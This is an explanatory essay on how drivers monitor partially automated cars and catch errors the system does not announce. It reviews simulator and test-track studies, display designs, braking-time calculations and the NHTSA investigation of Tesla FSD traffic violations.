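Long looks are the easiest sign to measure. Gaspar and Carney found that with partial automation on, drivers took longer single looks away from the road and spent more total time looking away within a cluster of looks. These clusters can be dangerous even when each look is short, because a driver who returns to the road for only half a second between looks at the screen has barely refocused before looking away again. In *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, Morando, Victor and Dozza call this switching back and forth "visual time-sharing" and treat it as characteristic of an inattentive driver.

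In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. MIT CTL's *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026) says that the infotainment system distracted the Ford's driver during a navigation-related search. If the same screen also shows the traffic, a driver could start with a legitimate check of the traffic and move on to a similar task without looking up.

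A driver can also watch for milder signs of her own inattention. If she looks up and the car ahead is much closer than she expected, she looked at the screen for too long. If the indicator comes on and she has no idea what is in the next lane, she has been neglecting her mirrors. She can notice both on an ordinary trip, without waiting for the car to make a mistake.

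## Noticing an error the car does not announce

A driver who is watching the road still has to notice when the car makes a mistake without warning her. Some of these mistakes change how the car moves. If it starts to drift out of its lane, she can feel the movement and see the lane markings shift to one side. But if the software misses a pedestrian, the car keeps moving smoothly at the same speed, and the only sign of the error is that it hasn't started to brake.

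At first, a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian looks like one that will brake late. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently (at 2 m/s²) must start about 48 metres before the pedestrian, while one that brakes hard (at 6 m/s²) can wait until 16 metres. The car covers the distance between those two points in 2.3 seconds. In that time, the driver has to realize that the car isn't going to brake, and brake herself.

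### When the car drifts out of its lane

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as using a phone), studied lane drift with 30 drivers in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. The simulated car drove along a motorway at 70 mph while the drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Twelve times per driver, the automation switched off and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to notice. No alarm sounded, but a symbol on the dashboard showed that the automation was off.

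The drivers resumed control after all 360 failures. In one of their two drives, they only had to watch the road and read out words from roadside signs. In the other, they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. They took about 2.2 seconds to respond with the arrow task and 1.5 seconds without it. (The paper's text appears to swap these two averages, but its conclusion that the arrows slowed people down is clear.) The centre of the car crossed into another lane after roughly 1 in 5 failures with the arrow task and 1 in 12 without it.

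Detecting every failure was easier than it sounds, because a car that nobody is steering drifts further every second until even a distracted driver notices. With no obstacle in the way, she can still recover. The drivers also knew from their instructions that the automation would fail without warning. They still got faster with practice, averaging 2.2 seconds for the first failures in a drive and 1.6 seconds for the last.

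An error that is easier to notice can also be harder to correct. On curves, the car visibly stopped following the road, and drivers responded in 1.5 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds on straights. Yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on curves, where drivers had to steer more to get the car back on course.

Drivers seem to have used the dashboard symbol to confirm what they had felt. When they were not doing the arrows task, 19% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) fell on the area around the symbol in the ten seconds before a failure, and 33% in the two seconds after it. The symbol was useful because it changed when the automation failed. But a Tesla that has failed to detect a pedestrian still shows a blue steering-wheel icon, because the system is still on.

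Drivers can respond slowly even when their eyes are free to watch the road. In a 2020 experiment by Mole and colleagues, 20 people took longer to respond to silent steering failures while listening for certain letters in a stream of speech. Some drivers also see a hazard clearly and still crash into it.

### When the car drives on as if the road were clear

In *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness*, Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues (2023) tested how 24 drivers responded to an obstacle that the car failed to detect. The drivers answered emails on a phone during a simulated highway drive, and their pay depended on how many they handled correctly. The researchers told them to keep monitoring the road and the automation, but gave no hint that an undetected obstacle might appear. At the end of the drive, the car ahead swerved and revealed a dead deer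 in the lane. The automation didn't react, and the drivers had just under five seconds before they reached the deer.

Three of the 24 drivers hit the deer because they looked up too late to take control. With only one event per driver, the true rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The conditions were also unusually bad, because the drivers had a financial reason to look at the phone and the simulated car, unlike most real Level 2 cars, never alerted them to look up.

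A further analysis suggests why these three drivers were late. Schwarz and colleagues used each driver's earlier glances to simulate when the driver would next look up if nothing outside attracted attention, and the real times fell within the simulated ranges. This is a loose test, because a wide range can fit many outcomes, but it suggests that the drivers looked up about when they would have anyway. If so, the swerving car ahead, an obvious warning to anyone watching the road, did little to alert drivers who were reading emails. Whether they saw the deer in time depended largely on the timing of their usual glances.

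### Catching errors and taking over unnecessarily

The share of errors that drivers catch is hard to interpret on its own. A driver who braked for every pedestrian near the kerb would catch every missed pedestrian, but she would hardly be using the automation. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, therefore combines two rates. H is the share of real errors at which the driver takes over, and F is the share of harmless situations at which she does. Her ability to tell them apart is

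d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 85% becomes about 1.04 and 5% about −1.64). A driver who takes over at 85% of errors and 5% of harmless situations has a d′ of 2.68. One who also catches 85% of errors but takes over in 40% of harmless situations has a d′ of only 1.29.

A driver with the same ability can catch more or fewer errors depending on how much evidence she needs before she acts. In the earlier invented example, she has 200 encounters a day. If she took over unnecessarily in 5% of them, or ten times a day, she would probably soon become more reluctant. Suppose she cut her unnecessary takeovers to 1 in 1,000 encounters, or one every five days. With the same d′ of 2.68, she would catch only 34% of errors. She might notice some of the others a second later, when the evidence is stronger, but by then it may be too late to brake.

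People in experiments usually expect errors, which makes them more ready to take over. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated car was on course for a side collision with a motorcycle in every automated drive. Participants had been told that the system was still in development and that its detection errors could lead to collisions. The motorcycle's position varied so that people couldn't learn where to look, but anyone who had done one or two drives could guess that something would go wrong. A driver who hasn't had to intervene for months will probably need more evidence before she acts. She may also get worse at detecting hazards within a single 40-minute drive.

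### An experiment with detections and planned paths

A windscreen display that shows what the car has detected or where it plans to go might help drivers notice a hazard the car has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested both ideas with 48 drivers at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The drivers were aged 23 to 42, and all owned or were familiar with cars that have driver-assistance systems. Each drove a simulator with one of four versions of a head-up display, either by day or at night, making eight groups of six.

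| Display | Normal driving | During a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | The road alone | The road alone |
| Detections | Coloured boxes and labels on detected objects | No box on the hazard |
| Planned path | A green line showing the next 3–5 seconds, with a shaded stopping zone | The line runs into the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | No box on the hazard, and the line runs into it |

Each driver faced six silent failures on a loop of city streets. In three of them, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out and a construction zone. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first. One pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car and another from behind an advertising board. At a left turn, trees and fences blocked the view of crossing traffic. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the parked car, was visible for 8 to 15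 seconds.

The researchers counted a takeover as successful if, before the collision, the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. The simulator then paused, and the driver rated her situation awareness, her trust in the system and how safe she had felt.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, or about 85%, on average 1.1 seconds before the collision. They took over more often, and about a second earlier, when the hazard was in plain view. At night they took over less often and 0.6 seconds later. After adjustment for drivers' ratings and other factors, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times as high by day as at night. Takeover rates of 97% by day and 68% at night, for example, would give that ratio.

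The type of display made no significant overall difference to whether drivers took over (p = .2). If all four displays worked equally well, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about one experiment in five.

The displays did affect how drivers rated their awareness and their trust in the car. Those who saw the car's detections rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than those who had no display. Drivers who saw both the detections and the planned path rated it 0.45 points lower than those who saw the detections alone, perhaps because the view was more cluttered. Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, and showing both raised it by 20.8, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. Trust rose even though these drivers had watched the car make up to six dangerous errors, and seeing the path did not clearly improve how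 often they caught its errors.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays help drivers take over by improving their situation awareness. They base this on a path analysis, which splits a display's effect into a part that runs through awareness and a remainder. For the planned path, the part through awareness was +0.33 on the model's scale and the remainder was −0.34, so the total was almost zero. For the detections, the two parts were +0.43 and +0.01. This is more promising, but the remainder is so uncertain (95% interval −0.68 to +0.70) that the total could easily be zero as well.

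### Problems with the experiment

The timing of the ratings also weakens the argument about awareness. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian will probably say she understood the situation, and one who has just hit him probably won't. Taking over may therefore have raised the ratings, rather than awareness leading drivers to take over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. Researchers can avoid this problem by freezing the simulator before the outcome and asking the driver what is around her.

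The experiment found no significant difference between displays, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. Only 12 drivers used each display, and the researchers calculated that the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. There were 218 events, or about 55 per display. Even if all the events were independent, a comparison of two displays would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss an increase in the takeover rate from 80% to 90%.

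Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should have produced 288 events, but Wang and colleagues report only 218 and don't explain what happened to the other 70. They also count 218 muscle recordings, so they may have dropped events with unusable recordings. However, several of their statistical models have about 238 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of things the model estimates), which fits 288 events and is impossible with 218. The true takeover rate was 89% if drivers took over in all 70 missing events and 65% if they took over in none.

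Even a correct count would not show how many crashes the drivers prevented, because a light press of the brake just before impact counted as a success. Drivers had an average of 1.1 seconds. If the car was travelling at 50 km/h, it would cover 15 metres in that time but need about 16 metres to stop with hard braking, so the average driver would hit the hazard at low speed unless she steered around it. However, the average may include events without a takeover as zeros, in which case the drivers who did take over had about 1.3 seconds, just enough to stop.

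The drivers were also on alert, because they had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six in a single drive. The researchers recorded unnecessary takeovers but don't report how many there were, so readers can't calculate d′ or tell whether any display made drivers better at distinguishing errors from normal driving.

Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about night driving. Their results section and table both show that drivers were less aware of their surroundings at night, by 0.25 points in the table. Yet their discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers trusted the system less after dark and were more aware of their surroundings. Drivers' muscles tensed in preparation more often at night, but drivers also took over later and less often, so any extra vigilance did not make up for the darkness.

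While a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked car, the software has nothing to draw a box around, and a straight path past the parked car looks sensible. A display therefore looks the same whether or not the self-driving car will brake for him. It can reveal the error only once he steps out, when the driver has little time to look at anything but him. Displays should help more with hazards in plain view, but the researchers had too few drivers to test this.

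### Planned paths in other experiments

Other experiments also support showing the planned path. The U.S. Department of Transportation summarizes a 2019 simulator experiment by Ono and colleagues on "trajectory pointers", which mark where the car will be after a set time. Two versions of the display reduced collisions by 56% to 90%. With one version, participants had their hands on the wheel 4.02 seconds before the collision would have happened, compared with 2.20 seconds for the other. The Department calls this an 83% faster reaction, but the figures mean participants had 83% more time left. An extra 1.8 seconds would be very valuable to the driver in the earlier braking example, who had 2.3 seconds in total.

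In *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) tested the same idea specifically for silent failures. In their review, Wang and colleagues report that the projected path improved takeovers. The reasoning, according to *Walking the Line*, a presentation from Jung's group, is that a driver who can see the car's planned route might notice a coming crash in time, even without a takeover request.

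A path display can also reveal steering errors. In a thesis at LMU Munich, Wolfgang Spiessl found that drivers had particular difficulty recognizing slow drift out of a lane. He built a display that shows the car's predicted path over the next few moments, so the driver can see that path leave the lane before the car does. He also found that feedback through the steering wheel helped people recognize errors. Unlike a display, this feedback can alert a driver who is looking elsewhere, provided she is holding the wheel.

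In an online experiment, 394 Australian drivers looked at photographs of traffic with the car's planned path drawn on the road, and decided whether a human should intervene. They were right 87% of the time. Boxes around detected road users made no difference, and could hardly have helped, because they were the same whether the path was safe or dangerous. The experiment shows that people can understand a path display, but not that they can use it in time. They took 4.8 seconds on average to respond to a dangerous path, including the time to click an answer. No group saw the photographs without a path, so the experiment did not test whether showing the path improved people's decisions.

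The results are less encouraging for city driving. Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler (2021), in *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, compared a windscreen display with a baseline version during malfunctions of a partially automated car. They concluded that the windscreen display had more potential to prevent crashes. Drivers using it also looked less at the instrument cluster and trusted the system more. But there were many crashes with both versions, and the researchers concluded that partially automated city driving needs another fallback.

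### Showing how certain the system is

A car can also show the driver when its software is uncertain. In 2013, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tested a symbol that appeared when a simulated car was uncertain. Drivers who saw it had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, and they trusted the system more. In the same year, Helldin and colleagues gave drivers a continuous indication of how well the car could drive itself. Compared with drivers without the indication, these drivers took over faster when necessary, but they spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the system less.

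Drivers responded better in both experiments, although trust rose in one and fell in the other, so a change in trust alone can't show whether a display makes supervision safer. The extra time that Helldin's drivers spent looking away was harmless as long as the indication fell whenever the car was in difficulty. If the car makes a mistake while the indication is high, they are worse off than they would be without the display. That can happen whenever the software misses an object completely, because an uncertainty display, like an alarm, can only reflect what the software has computed.

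Much of the research on these displays is about passengers, who don't have to supervise. Colley and Rukzio (2021) compared four ways of showing critical situations, such as a pedestrian crossing unexpectedly, to 20 people in virtual reality. All four increased trust. Increasing trust is a reasonable goal for a passenger who can't do anything about the pedestrian, but a Level 2 driver who feels equally reassured may check less.

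Colley and colleagues (2023) use a more demanding standard, "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They describe an earlier display that labelled pedestrians as crossing, staying on the pavement or uncertain. The "uncertain" label is the most useful to a supervisor because it shows her which pedestrians to watch.

### When a display helps and when it only reassures

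A display can help the driver notice an error only if it looks different when the car has made one. A planned path that runs through a visible obstacle or slowly leaves the lane meets this condition, but the blue steering-wheel icon looks the same whether or not the car has made an error. A missing box also looks different, but is easy to overlook or dismiss as another harmless omission.

The difference also has to appear early enough, and where the driver is already looking. In the experiments with windscreen displays, the box or line appeared directly over the road, so drivers could compare the two at a glance. The planned path on a Model 3's touchscreen probably helps less with sudden hazards, because the driver has to look away from the road to see it.

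Real displays may also be less accurate than experimental ones. Wang and colleagues removed the box whenever the simulated car was meant to miss something. In a real car, a missing box is a less reliable sign of an error. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on lane keeping in production cars, notes that researchers had not established whether even the simple lane-detection status on the dashboard reflects what the system perceives.

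A display most clearly shows that it only reassures drivers when their trust stays high as the car is about to make a mistake. In the Australian photograph study, drivers rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 when the planned path was safe and 2.2 when it was dangerous, so the display correctly showed them when to trust the car. Wang and colleagues' display of the planned path raised average trust during a series of failures without clearly increasing takeovers, which looks much more like reassurance.

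A carmaker could test its display by having drivers supervise the same routes with and without errors, and counting takeovers in both. A display that helps drivers notice errors would increase takeovers when the car makes an error without increasing them when it drives correctly. One that only reassures drivers would reduce takeovers in both cases, and drivers might well prefer it because they would interrupt the car less often.

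## Deciding to take over, and doing it in time

A driver who has seen a hazard still has to conclude that the car won't deal with it. The car brakes for parked cars every day, so she is usually right not to intervene, but if she is wrong, she can crash even while watching the road.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied this on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom developed driving automation. Each sat for half an hour at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h, steering itself almost perfectly. Two researchers rode along, one as a backup driver.

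After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. The drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle from a bend about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car ahead then hid it again. When that car pulled out, the Volvo was about 60 metres from the obstacle, or three seconds away. Hard braking from 70 km/h stops the car in about 27 metres, so a driver could take a second and a half to react and still stop in time.

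In the first experiment, the Volvo braked by itself two seconds before impact. Only 1 of the 30 drivers steered before then, though they had about a second to react after the obstacle reappeared. One driver was asleep, and when a researcher later asked them to press the brake, they pressed the accelerator.

In the other two experiments, the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. With a sample this size, the true rate for similar drivers could be from about 19% to 39%.

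| Experiment | Obstacle | Hands required on the wheel | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Rubbish bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Rubbish bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Dummy car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Rubbish bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Dummy car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

These drivers knew more about the system than most car buyers do. Those in the second experiment read a two-page manual on its limits. Those in the third had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer to avoid them.

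The researchers also reminded drivers to pay attention. One of them watched the driver's face on video and triggered a message whenever the driver looked away from the road for more than 3.4 seconds. Half the drivers in the third experiment also got a message if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds. The reminders seem to have made drivers watch the road more. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in the second and third experiments watched the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment, which had no reminders.

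The reminders may have prevented some crashes, but not all. The only drivers without reminders were in the first experiment, where the car braked for them, so there is no crash rate without reminders to compare. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to. Holding the wheel clearly wasn't enough to prevent every crash, though the groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

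### Why they waited

Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers who crashed expected the car to act. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined video of the same 76 drivers, timed their reactions, and grouped the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
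|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First visible surprise, before reaching the obstacle | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Started to steer, before reaching the obstacle | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but drivers with high trust then waited 0.8 seconds longer before steering (times are medians). The four drivers with middling trust all avoided the obstacle. About half of those who crashed never steered at all. In interviews, some said they had trusted the car, and others said they had realized too late that it wasn't going to act.

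As in the windscreen-display experiment, the drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who crashed may have overstated it to explain the crash. The difference in timing doesn't settle whether they did, because it also depends on how the ratings divided the drivers.

Inattention may have contributed too. In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road. But in the third experiment, 6 of the 16 who crashed had looked away in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. A follow-up analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the half-hour drive. People who trust a car more may also watch the road less, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of trust and inattention.

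A test track also gives drivers reasons not to intervene. There was no other traffic, a researcher could take over, and hitting a rubbish bag would hurt nobody. Two of those who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to act. However, people hit the dummy car about as often as the bag (27% and 28%), so the bag's harmlessness probably doesn't explain much. The study had no group driving by hand, which would have shown how many people hit such an obstacle without automation.

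One earlier error was not enough to make drivers cautious. Halfway through the second experiment, the Volvo slowly drifted into the lane to the left, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing for the 8 to 18 seconds before it steered back. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag.

### How long a driver can wait at a red light

A driver approaching a red light can calculate how long she can wait for the car to brake before she has to brake herself. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 67 metres and hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 29 metres.

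Suppose the car normally brakes gently for the light, starting 67 metres from the stop line. As with an undetected pedestrian, the first sign that it has missed the light is that it doesn't brake at that point. The driver can still stop at the line if she is braking hard by 29 metres. The car takes 1.9 seconds to cover the 38 metres between those points.

Those 1.9 seconds include her reaction time. In the Leeds simulator experiment on lane drift, drivers who were watching the road took about 1.5 seconds to respond. A driver who takes that long to brake has only 0.4 seconds left to decide that the car isn't going to stop. In that time, a gently braking car slows by about 4 km/h, or less if it eases into the braking. If she takes half a second too long, she crosses the line at 43 km/h.

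If g is the car's usual deceleration and h is the hardest braking the road allows, the time between the two braking points is

(v/2) × (1/g − 1/h)

If the car usually brakes later, at 4 m/s², the driver has only 1.1 seconds, which is less than their reaction time. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the original 1.9 seconds shrink to 1.3.

By the same formula, the driver has less time at lower speeds, because the two braking points move closer together. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) she has just under a second. If she waits for the car to brake and it doesn't, she will stop about five metres past the line even if she reacts in 1.5 seconds. That may still be short of the crossing traffic, and a collision would be less severe than at higher speeds.

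A driver can gain some time by moving her foot over the brake as soon as she sees the red light. She can also start braking before she knows whether the car would have braked on its own.

### Taking over early or late

The earlier a driver takes over, the more often she does so unnecessarily. To see how quickly unnecessary takeovers increase, suppose the car in the 20 m/s example starts braking 67 metres from the line on average, with a standard deviation of 8 metres. The driver takes over if the car hasn't started to brake by a certain point, and needs 1.5 seconds to react.

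| Driver decides at | Red lights with an unnecessary takeover | Speed at the line if the car has missed the light |
|---|---|---|
| 69 metres | 59% | Stops, without braking fully |
| 59 metres | 16% | Stops, with hard braking |
| 49 metres | 1.2% | 43 km/h |
| 39 metres | 0.02% | 60 km/h |

The driver who decides at 39 metres takes over unnecessarily at only one red light in 4,500, but when the car has missed the light, she barely slows it before the junction. The driver who stops at the line decides one second earlier.

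If the car misses 1 red light in 10,000, a driver who decides at 59 metres makes about 1,600 unnecessary takeovers for every necessary one. An unnecessary takeover is only a small inconvenience here, because the car has to stop anyway and the driver just has to brake and switch the system back on. Even if only one missed light in ten led to a crash, taking over early would be worthwhile as long as the crash was more than 16,000 times as bad as that inconvenience.

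Taking over early is less attractive when a car driving correctly would have carried on. A driver who brakes for every pedestrian standing near a fast road may surprise the lorry driver behind her, and she gains nothing if the pedestrian stays on the pavement. She could instead cover the brake and wait for another sign, such as the pedestrian turning towards the road.

A predictable car makes this choice much easier. If the car's braking point varied by 4 metres instead of 8, the driver who decides at 59 metres would take over unnecessarily at 2% of red lights instead of 16%, even if the car still missed just as many lights. Tesla's warning that its system may appear to behave inconsistently therefore matters to a supervisor even when every stop is safe.

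Drivers tend to act later when a car is driving itself. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with automation than without it, and had less time left before a collision. Most anticipated hazards when driving manually, but with automation they were more likely to wait and react.

Some experienced users learn where to expect trouble. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* includes accounts from people who used the beta version of FSD. One driver predicted a mistake while waiting to turn right as a woman stood at the crossing, thinking "My car's gonna try to hit her". When the light turned green, the car did turn towards her. Another driver had to recognize the mistake as it happened. The display drew a passing train as a row of lorries and then removed it, and the driver braked when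 the car accelerated towards the level crossing. A third driver would have hit an object in the road if their fiancé hadn't pointed it out.

### Foreseeing an error from video

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, tried to measure how often people see such mistakes coming. They collected 277 clips that drivers had posted online of what they call "micro accidents", such as sudden braking, weaving in the lane or a wrong lane change. They describe the systems as Level 3, although these include Tesla's, which is Level 2.

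Half of the clips showed a risky lane change, a wrong turn or a traffic violation. In these clips, the car generally gave no warning and didn't correct itself, so the driver had to notice the problem on their own. Warning sounds were more common when the car failed to stay in its lane.

The clips rarely showed the drivers, so Xiang and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imagine supervising the car. They ended 40 of the clips 0.4 seconds before the event. In just 61 of 189 valid responses (32%), the viewer expected something to happen.

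The paper's highlights describe this as two-thirds of "drivers" failing to recognize the risk. But the participants watched a short video on a screen and couldn't feel the car move or look around, and the drivers in the clips may have done better or worse. People are also more likely to post surprising events than predictable ones, which would make the clips harder than everyday errors.

The experiment also had no clips in which nothing happened. If viewers had predicted trouble in a third of such clips too, their 32% would show no ability to foresee errors.

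Viewers' ratings of risk depended more on how bad an event would be than on how likely it was, so they may have paid too little attention to likely errors that seemed minor. They also thought an event more likely when the car's screen showed the lane lines wrongly (4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 when the screen showed nothing unusual). A visible display error can therefore make people more suspicious, at least when they have little else to do.

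### When the car acts before the driver can

At a red light, the driver knows roughly when the car should brake, but she has no such reference point when it suddenly does something she had no reason to expect. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The investigation covers about 2.88 million cars.

The agency started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Forty-four came from complaints, and the other 14 from the media and from crash reports that carmakers must file. Only 3 of the 44 complaints involved a crash, so most describe errors that a driver corrected or that did no harm. The 58 incidents can't show how often FSD makes these errors, because many drivers who correct one never report it.

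Many of the reports concern red lights. In six crash reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Eighteen complaints and one media report also allege that the car didn't stop fully, didn't stay stopped or didn't detect and display the signal correctly.

At least some of the cars in the crash reports seem to have stopped completely before driving into the junction. A driver might reasonably relax once the car has stopped. But if it then pulls away at 2 m/s² with crossing traffic eight metres ahead, she has only about 2.4 seconds to start braking, which is easy if she is watching the light but not if she has just picked up her phone.

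In the second large group, two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports describe cars that moved into opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road in the wrong direction. A smaller group describes cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some incidents fall into more than one group.

A sudden move into an opposing lane can leave even an attentive driver without enough time. Two cars that are each two metres wide and centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes pass each other with 1.5 metres between them. If one car moves sideways at 1 m/s, it closes that gap in 1.5 seconds, about when a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time starts to steer back. If the car had signalled three seconds before moving and the driver had noticed, she could have stopped the manoeuvre before it began.

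NHTSA is asking whether sudden manoeuvres by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision". It plans to examine what warning drivers received, how long they had to respond, and how well the system detects and displays traffic signals. It will also consider how the system responds to lane markings and wrong-way signs, and whether similar errors occur at railway crossings. If drivers had no realistic chance to intervene, following Tesla's instruction to stay fully attentive would not solve the problem.

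Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the error might be repeatable. NHTSA says Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report republished by Sina, adds that Tesla did not initially respond to the investigation but updated its software that week. It also quotes a complaint that Tesla had neither solved the problem nor acknowledged it. A fix at one junction doesn't show whether the car will handle a similar junction elsewhere.

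NHTSA opened PE25012 as a preliminary evaluation, which looks into whether there may be a safety defect. The next stage is an engineering analysis, which according to Land Line means the agency has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports an upgrade to that stage, but for a separate investigation, which concerns crashes in poor visibility.

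Failures to stop can also be fatal. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that the car's driver assistance was on.

### Braking, steering and sharing the wheel

After deciding to act, the driver can brake or steer, and which works better depends partly on speed. Moving a car two metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second. On a fast road, at 20 m/s, the car travels 20 metres in that time but needs 29 metres to stop, so steering can avoid an obstacle in a shorter distance. In town, at 10 m/s, it travels 10 metres but can stop in about 7, so braking is better.

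Steering around an obstacle helps only if the space beside the car is clear. A supervisor who hasn't been checking her mirrors may swerve into another car, whereas braking in her own lane reduces the force of a collision even when she is too late to prevent it. In the Volvo experiments, only 6 of the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle braked, and none of those who crashed did. Most steered, perhaps because they had just seen the car ahead go around the obstacle and the track was otherwise empty.

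Whether the driver should brake or steer also depends on the car's error. If the car has started a bad lane change, braking alone may leave it across two lanes, so she has to steer. Having her hands on the wheel may help more in this case than when there is an obstacle ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers corrected a lane drift that came without warning more successfully when the car required hands on the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road.

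In a Tesla, steering or braking switches the system off, so a driver who grabs the wheel also becomes responsible for the car's speed. Engineers call this traded control, because either the driver or the system is in control. The alternative is shared control, in which the driver and the system both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. The driver can feel which way the system is steering and correct it without switching it off.

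Researchers at Delft University of Technology compared the two in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the motorcycle experiment mentioned earlier. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The simulated car held its speed at 50 km/h, and the participants could only steer. Each did four drives with shared control and four with traded control, and every drive included a silent failure.

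Participants reacted faster with shared control than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, which is a large difference. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision, but only by 0.35 standard deviations. The second result is the better guide to safety, because some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared control, reaction time ended when the participant's force on the wheel opposed the car's, but with traded control it ended when the participant had taken authority from the car.

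Shared control also has a drawback when the car is wrong, because the driver has to steer against it. Some participants felt the wheel was forcing them into a manoeuvre, and one said this made them feel less responsible. Under traded control, the simulated car began to take the steering back once the participant had applied little force for more than a second, and several people complained of the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover.

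Participants who reacted more slowly also tended to feel more in control. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like taking control than an early, small one. If so, a driver's confidence after a takeover is weak evidence that she acted in time.

The researchers call their findings preliminary, and their two steering systems were deliberately simple. The participants couldn't brake and were expecting errors. The experiment supports shared control mainly for people who already have their hands on the wheel and expect to use them. It doesn't show that feeling the car's steering would have led the trusting drivers on the Volvo track to act sooner, because a car that hasn't detected an obstacle keeps steering straight ahead.

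## Staying attentive over long drives and months of use

A driver who catches an error ten minutes into a trip might miss the same error an hour later, or after owning the car for six months. Tiredness, growing trust in the system and deliberately ignoring the instructions to supervise it can all cause this, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Three ways to stop watching

The longer people watch for rare events, the worse they get at detecting them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. It starts within a single drive, and a driver may respond late even if she looks at the road throughout. Over-reliance grows over many trips in which the car does nothing wrong. An over-reliant driver sees a stopped van but assumes the car will brake for it, as many of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track seem to have done. In deliberate neglect, the driver knows she should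 be watching but reads a message anyway.

| | Develops over | What an observer would see | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Minutes | Eyes on the road, but slow or missing responses | A break |
| Over-reliance | Days to months | Fewer checks, and a long wait before acting | Seeing the car make mistakes |
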